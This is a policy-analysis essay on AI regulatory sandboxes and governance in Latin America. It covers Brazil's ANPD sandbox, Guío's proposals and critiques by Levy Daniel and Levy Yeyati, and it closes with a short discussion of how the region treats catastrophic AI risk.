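An AI centre at the University of São Paulo runs the tests with the ANPD. Six cycles are planned, and a full cycle has three phases. Companies first describe their systems on standard forms, then the team tests what they supply, and finally each company receives an individual opinion that guides the next cycle.

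A company uses the forms to explain how data move through its system, when the system should not be used, and whether it depends on outside software that updates automatically. The company must also report changes between cycles, which matters because an updated model may behave differently from the one the team tested. A separate form rates the maturity of each critical component. For Prevvine, the university plans to use HarpIA, a platform that records every question, answer and human judgement. Five health professionals from different parts of Brazil are each to give the assistant 30 prompts.

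The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and covered only preparation. The team connected Prevvine's assistant to HarpIA after three rounds of adjustments. For Synapse, it arranged a secure connection and set aside a dedicated computer. Metatext could take part only after the scope of its tests was reduced, and the university had not yet chosen a method for them. The ANPD lists points to examine later, such as whether users can trace the sources of Prevvine's answers and how well Synapse documents its risks. It states that these points are not conclusions about compliance.

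Its firm findings are about how to run a sandbox. The teams needed better communication and a protocol for synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones). Although the project concerned data protection, companies had also been emailing documents to the university coordinator's own account when they should have used a shared platform.

The project has changed since CAF helped design it. The forms still include Article 20, but the tests now also cover anonymisation, security and the quality of medical answers, and one of the three products manages crowds in railway stations. The monitoring report names no one from CAF, although Lucas Costa dos Anjos, one of the ANPD's authors in 2023, sits on the commission in charge. The report also mentions no rule that the ANPD has suspended for the companies. Brazil's sandbox is far better organised than Colombia's, but it too could fall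 short of Guío's definition unless later cycles test a rule or a new interpretation of one.

### Settling disputes over denied benefits

Guío's other Brazilian project would relax rules, but only the internal rules of the body running the test. The Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in legal matters, was developing an AI system to settle disputes with people whose social security claims the government had denied. Many of these disputes end up in court. The system would look for patterns among the denials, flag people who may have qualified, and help officials draft settlements.

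Guío and the federal attorney Eliza Victória Lemos designed a sandbox for the Attorney General's Office of Brazil in *Regulatory Sandbox* (2025). They planned four stages over 12 months, including six or seven months of testing. During the test, the office could suspend its requirement that people draft legal documents by hand, adjust internal deadlines and try new ways of verifying users' identities. It could reverse any of these changes if a risk appeared.

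Lemos and Guío list five possible hypotheses:

- the legitimacy of legal reasoning written by AI;
- officials' acceptance of AI-assisted drafting;
- the lawfulness of using the data to train and validate the system;
- the role of AI in out-of-court settlements;
- whether people can explain and audit the system's results.

These are topics more than hypotheses, because no result could prove any of them wrong. A testable hypothesis might be that attorneys can trace every legal claim in at least 95% of the drafts to a valid source. The planned evaluation has the same weakness, because its criteria of institutional integrity, technical performance and trust have no target figures. The oversight committee consists of two units of the Attorney General's Office itself. To learn whether the system treats claimants fairly, the office would also have to check a sample of the denials the system did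 not flag, since those could include people the system missed.

The paper ends by claiming "compelling evidence of improved efficiency" and shorter processing times, but it contains no data to support this and everywhere else describes the tests as still to come. In his preface, Guío praises the team for developing the project "in record time" with RESMA, a year after warning in his ECLAC paper that sandboxes have no shortcuts.

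### Objections to the method

Cost is the most obvious problem for a small regulator. Guío recommends keeping teams small, finding partners and using RESMA to avoid sandboxes that an agency isn't ready for. Brazil's experience only partly supports him. The ANPD lists seven people on its commission and supervision team, and it also needs the university's researchers, for a sandbox with only three companies. Partners make such a project affordable, but they may take the expertise with them when they leave, and Guío concedes that nobody has established how much knowledge officials retain.

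Sandboxes can also favour the companies that get in. Guío cites research from the Bank for International Settlements that found financial technology firms raised 15% more capital after entering Britain's sandbox. He presents this as a benefit, but a rival that was not selected would see it as an unfair advantage. He also reports a concern about "risk-washing", in which people trust a product too readily because it has been through a sandbox. Colombia's terms invited this by promising that the authority's involvement would increase public trust, although the authority would see only designs. Guío wants clear selection criteria and published results, which would help outsiders judge what a company's participation is worth.

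Small samples limit what a regulator can learn, even from a well-run test. If Prevvine's assistant gave a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts, a test of 150 independent prompts would still have about a 22% chance of finding none (0.99 to the power of 150). The test could reveal common faults, but it could not show that the assistant was safe for thousands of patients. Three products from three different industries are also weak evidence for a general rule on explanation. Guío recommends sustained effort and systems that can handle more participants, but this would cost more.

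A government might also use a sandbox as a reason to postpone binding law, as it might use Guío's earlier advice to settle ethics before regulation. Guío replies that sandboxes adapt faster than legislation, and cites the European Union's AI Act as a slow law that failed to address generative AI. However, the final Act does cover general-purpose models, including generative ones. Brazil's sandbox was also slow, with nearly two and a half years between the consultation and the first, preparatory cycle.

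In its work on sandboxes, Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights organisation, also finds it unclear how new AI rules in the region will fit with existing law on data, consumers, competition and due process. A sandbox run by one agency cannot settle this alone, which is a good argument for the cross-sector model Guío proposed in 2020. The ANPD has moved towards that model with a form on which the team records the other laws and authorities that apply to each product. Bennett and Guio's *A Sandbox Playbook* (2026) extends the method to digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which online services depend.

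Guío and the ANPD both hoped that Brazil's sandbox would inform Bill 2338 of 2023, which sorts AI systems by risk and requires strong human oversight of high-risk ones. Users of high-risk systems must understand the systems' limits and the danger of relying on them too much. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, 15 months before the sandbox's first cycle began, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill was still before Congress when the Attorney General's Office of Brazil published its design in 2025, so evidence from the sandbox could reach legislators only late in the process, or help the ANPD apply the law once it exists.

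## The case for Latin American leadership in AI governance

Guío has argued since at least 2021 that Latin American countries can help shape how the world governs AI, and he has grown bolder. In his 2021 essay, *How the OECD AI Policy Observatory has shaped Colombia*, he wrote that he and his collaborators had committed to becoming regional leaders and, "who knows, maybe one day global leaders". He later advised the region's governments on generative AI. In September 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center, he wrote in ReVista that the region "can lead—not just follow—in shaping the future of technology".

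### Learning by comparison

The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, about a year old when Guío wrote about it, is an online database of governments' AI initiatives. Because he thinks each country's experience of AI is unique, he wants governments to study what others have tried rather than simply copy it, work out which of their own ideas are new and which are weak, and set measurable goals.

He also values the Observatory as a source of pressure. He says several Colombian agencies began to treat the initiatives they reported to the OECD as a commitment to the world as well as to their own country. When he worked with the Peruvian government's group of AI experts, he told them several times to "imagine how awesome this would look in the Observatory", and saw their spirits rise.

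Officials who face no sanctions may still act to protect their reputation, but their reputation depends on what outsiders can see. A strategy or task force looks good in a database as soon as a government announces it, whether or not any agency later changes what it does. Colombia's Ethical Framework earned this kind of credit without evidence that it had changed any agency's system. Guío was also writing about an OECD product on the OECD's own website, and he mentions no drawbacks.

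### Colombia's influence on its neighbours

Guío's most ambitious claim in the 2021 essay is that Colombia's interest in ethical AI had "a ripple effect in Latin America". He writes that Peru, Chile and Brazil have since made ethics a priority in their national strategies, and that countries in Central Europe asked about Colombia's approach after finding it in the Observatory. He does not quote any of the strategies or name an official who borrowed from Colombia, so his case depends on the order of events.

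In Brazil's case, Colombia's work may not even have come first. The Brazilian government opened a public consultation on its AI strategy, including ethical use, in December 2019, a month after CONPES 3975 and eight months before Guío's discussion draft. Brazil, Chile, Peru and Colombia had all endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, and those principles already called for fair, transparent and accountable AI. This common source explains the resemblance more simply than Colombian influence does. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is a less likely source, because Guío was describing the strategies in July 2021 and member states did not adopt the final text until that November, although drafts had circulated earlier.

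Peru supports his case better, because he worked on its strategy himself and could have brought Colombian ideas with him. Yet he recalls that the Peruvian team used the Observatory "as a factor in every detail of the strategy", which suggests that the OECD mattered at least as much. He also collaborated with Chile's government, but the essay does not describe what he contributed. CAF and the Inter-American Development Bank worked with several governments in the same years, so those governments could have received similar advice without any of them copying Colombia.

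Stronger evidence of Colombian influence would be a neighbour's strategy that adopted something distinctive from the Colombian framework, such as its separate principle on children's rights or its planned move from human-in-the-loop to human-over-the-loop control. General commitments to transparency or fairness cannot establish that influence because nearly every government makes them. Even if Peru clearly borrowed from Colombia, the explanation might be only that both countries had used the same consultant.

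### Six measures for generative AI

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Guío published *Generative AI* (2023) with Elisabeth Sylvan, a colleague at the Berkman Klein Center. The Center published it in English and CAF in Spanish, as Sylvan notes in *Essay on 'Generative AI'* (2023). Guío and Sylvan addressed it to governments due to meet in Santiago de Chile that October at a conference organised by UNESCO and CAF.

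Sylvan and Guío begin with jobs. Unemployment in the region averaged 7%, and the OECD had estimated that automation might put more than a quarter of Latin American jobs at risk. They ask for a response in proportion to the real risks. A ban on innovation, they argue, would cost the region its say in how companies design and deploy the new tools, while inaction would waste time and weaken its competitiveness. They propose six measures:

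1. Continue with existing AI policies and involve more of the public in them.
2. Identify the public benefits of generative AI and tell people about them, including faster replies from government agencies.
3. Define "societal guardrails" against problems such as plagiarism and falsehoods. Governments could offer ethical certificates for AI applications and oversee systems at every stage of design and deployment.
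4. Speed up regulatory experiments, including sandboxes, and write a first draft of AI legislation for the region.
5. Teach AI skills across the population, especially to women and children.
6. Cooperate by sharing the results of experiments, building common data infrastructure and considering an "AI Alliance in Latin America".

The fourth measure departs from Guío's position in 2020, when he wanted Colombia to agree on ethics before it passed a law. He and Sylvan recommend starting on a legal text straight away, though governments would still test their proposals before enacting extensive rules. They suggest that countries might put human rights ahead of technical requirements and procedure ahead of content. Such a law could require an agency to assess a chatbot's effect on people's rights and hear objections before using it, without specifying which chatbots are acceptable. The law would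 remain useful as the technology changed, but a careless agency could complete every step and still deploy a harmful system.

On education, they point to existing resources. Finland had set out to teach the basics of AI to 1% of its population, and a Colombian expert mission had produced Aprendeia.org, a free collection of Latin American materials. They warn that women in the region have less access to technology training and hold fewer technology jobs than men, so fewer of them would be able to influence how organisations use AI.

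Sylvan and Guío do not rank the six measures or estimate their cost, so their essay gives little help to a ministry that has to choose among them. A ministry with three specialists could not certify applications, run a sandbox, draft a law and redesign the school curriculum in the same year.

### An objection from within the region

Two months later, Maia Levy Daniel, a technology policy specialist affiliated with the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, disputed much of this advice in *AI Regulation in Latin America Requires a Thoughtful Process* (2023). She first challenged Sylvan and Guío's claim that the region's narrative about generative AI was negative on average and mostly about machines replacing people, arguing that governments and judges were, if anything, too keen. Legislators in Costa Rica had presented an AI bill that ChatGPT wrote, and judges in Colombia, Bolivia, Mexico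 and Peru had used ChatGPT in rulings and seemed eager to advertise it.

Both descriptions could be true, since workers may fear a tool that officials admire. But the essay was advice to governments, and if officials were already enthusiastic, they needed reasons for caution more than encouragement to publicise the benefits.

She also objected to treating Latin America as a unit, because some countries had strategies and were working on laws while others had neither, and the strength of democracy varied as widely. Sylvan and Guío briefly distinguished between countries at different stages, but they wanted a first draft of legislation "for the region". That fits poorly with Guío's 2021 essay, which assumed that each country's experience of AI was unique.

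Her most serious objection is to cooperation itself, because governments learn bad lessons from each other as well as good ones. She cites hate speech laws that restrict free expression, criminal laws that Venezuela, El Salvador and Nicaragua have used for censorship, and authoritarian governments that copied the problematic parts of Germany's law on online content. Sylvan and Guío wrote that "AI tools need to be vetted", but a government could use that vetting to silence critics.

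Sharing the results of a sandbox is safer than sharing the text of a law, because a censor has little use for evidence that a system failed. An alliance of governments that set common rules would be riskier, and Levy Daniel asks whether governments need to belong to it. She prefers a group of researchers and civil-society organisations that would advise each country on request. She also doubts that governments would keep their commitments. Argentina's AI strategy was published at the end of one administration, and the next administration ignored it.

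Governments meeting in Santiago signed a declaration on ethical AI and agreed to work towards a regional intergovernmental council. This was close to what Sylvan and Guío had proposed, though UNESCO and CAF were already planning the meeting before the essay appeared. Levy Daniel's doubt about continuity still applies to any such council, and Colombia has changed presidents twice since Guío wrote the Ethical Framework.

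### Leading on whose terms

In 2021 Guío called Colombia "a leader in the development of trustworthy AI". By 2025 he was claiming leadership for all of Latin America and the Caribbean, based on his eight years in regional policymaking. The subtitle of his ReVista essay, "Latin America's Quiet Leadership in the Age of AI", implies that some of this leadership already exists and that outsiders have overlooked it. However, a region can develop frameworks and run experiments early and still depend on other countries for the technology those frameworks govern.

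The Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati starts from that dependence in *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race*, where he describes a region caught between American and Chinese visions of the digital future and facing a "digital dependency trap". He wrote the article in August 2025, a month after the Trump administration published an AI action plan that, in his account, treats the technology as a zero-sum competition. He proposes digital non-alignment, a policy of not tying the region to either power.

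He also proposes domestic reforms. In Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*, he writes that good laws need capable institutions, and that many countries lack the expertise to audit AI systems or enforce compliance. He wants governments to set up national AI safety units to oversee high-risk systems and train regulators. Digital Watch's *AI regulation offers development opportunity for Latin America* summarises his examples of local adaptation, such as credit algorithms for people with little banking history and AI tools that handle the region's languages. He developed the theme in a technical note for the Inter-American Development Bank, *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025).

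Levy Yeyati and Guío both want rules that promote development, change with experience and draw on regional cooperation. They differ in emphasis. Levy Yeyati would build a permanent body of inspectors, while Guío has put more effort into temporary experiments. A small state could start with an experiment and keep the staff afterwards, but Colombia's privacy sandbox shows how easily a state can lose the lessons when no permanent unit records them.

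Technopolis Group, a consultancy that studied AI governance in Latin America for Canada's International Development Research Centre, warns that countries borrow or even copy AI rules from places with very different conditions. It argues that this can leave citizens unprotected and development goals unmet. Europe's rules are the most obvious candidates for copying. The Berkman Klein Center wrote in *Global AI Regulation* (2024) that the EU's AI Act had set off the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of European regulation to spread beyond Europe.

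Guío agrees that laws should suit the region, but he has borrowed heavily from elsewhere. His 2020 draft took tools from Singapore and New Zealand, and his essay with Sylvan recommends the United States' Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a good reference. Borrowing does no harm where local conditions make no difference, as with an F1 score, which means the same thing in any country. But a risk matrix is useful only to an agency with people who can fill it in honestly and a superior who will act on a bad result. Copying from a neighbour can fail for the same reasons as copying from the European Union, so Colombia's influence alone would not have given Peru rules that suited it.

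### The network's work on AI

As executive director of the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers, Guío now promotes his methods well outside Latin America. The network's AI work consists mainly of meetings, with some publications. The Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Regulation* describes a discussion that the center and the network held in May 2024 for policy experts from Africa, Latin America, the United States and the European Union.

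In June 2025, the network, UNESCO and the AI centre of Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency organised a workshop at UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics. In his invitation, *Join Us at UNESCO's AI Global Forum* (2025), Guío promised examples of sandboxes from Latin America and Asia. *Sandboxes*, which he co-wrote with Molnar, Gasser and others, later drew on that event and on a South African workshop about sandboxes for digital public infrastructure.

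Rwanda's Certa Foundation and the network brought together people from more than 20 countries in Accra, Ghana, on 30 September and 1 October 2025 to discuss AI governance and training in Africa. Certa's Fabiola Uwera (2025) thanked Guío and three others for their contributions, circulated a policy brief, and reported strong support for an African hub within the network. A member in Nairobi replied that some African countries' policy was to have no AI policy.

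Guío announced in *Welcoming New Centers to the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers* (2026) that five more centres, from Indonesia, Japan, South Africa and the United States, had joined the network by March 2026. The Policy Innovation Lab at South Africa's Stellenbosch University builds prototype AI tools for policymaking and trains officials. The Indonesian centre works on human-in-the-loop AI, among other subjects.

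He has taken a similar approach to relations between the United States and Mexico. In February 2025, experts met at Rice University's Baker Institute to discuss AI and the future of work. The university's *Baker Institute symposium explores AI and future of work* reports proposals for sandboxes to test ways of governing AI. Guío co-wrote the report that resulted from the meeting. In May 2026, he published an article with the Baker Institute that presents AI sandboxes as common ground for the two countries. In it, he argues that AI will be hard to govern with fixed rules alone because it changes quickly, crosses sectors and often behaves differently in different contexts.

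People with Latin American experience are also advising European regulators. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note supported by an EU-funded project, advises authorities on the sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires. Its contributors include Guío, an adviser to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, and Thiago Guimarães Moraes, one of the ANPD's authors in 2023. This is modest but concrete support for Guío's claim that the region can lead. Most of the network's other output shows that people met and exchanged ideas, but it is harder to establish whether any government then changed a rule.

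### Catastrophic risk

Most of this regional debate concerns jobs, rights, dependence and the quality of public services. Catastrophic risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control, gets much less attention. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers training programmes, technical research, regulation and funding, and describes regulation that only "occasionally brushes against catastrophic risk". It reports that newcomers now have a route into AI safety work, but that the region lacks the "anchors" to go with it.

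The same author argues that Latin Americans can worry about both superintelligence and sovereignty, since both are fears of disempowerment over different periods. A tax agency that relies on a foreign model it cannot inspect or replace has already given up some control, and it would give up more if the model became capable enough to make most of the agency's decisions. On this reading, Levy Yeyati's dependency trap could be an early stage of the problem that safety researchers describe.

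Guío has said little about catastrophic risks from AI in his main texts. In his 2020 draft, he treated general AI as a distraction from present harms. His essay with Sylvan lists plagiarism, falsehoods, and threats to jobs and fundamental rights, but not loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. The omission is not a denial of those risks, since an essay about public services and employment had no particular need to raise them. His seat on the OECD's expert group on AI and risk doesn't reveal his opinion either.

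The CybeRights Center note is more relevant to the subject. It advises providers of AI agents, which can split up a task and act on their own, to test the limits of what the agents may do, decide when an agent must refer a problem to a person, and build in points where people can intervene in time. The note does not attribute views to individual contributors, so this advice cannot be counted as Guío's.

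Latin Americans would share the consequences of an AI catastrophe, and governments in the region will have to take a position on the largest risks if they want to lead in AI governance. They do have reasons to leave catastrophic risk to others. The companies that build the most capable models are elsewhere, and regulators with small staffs already have to deal with leaked data and people wrongly denied benefits.

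These institutions would need some changes to help. Levy Yeyati's safety units would oversee "high-risk" systems, but AI laws usually apply that term to uses such as hiring or policing, so it might never cover a model with dangerous abilities. Guío's sandboxes test one product in one setting. If the danger came from the foreign model the product was built on, a national regulator would need access to that model, or an agreement with a government that had access.
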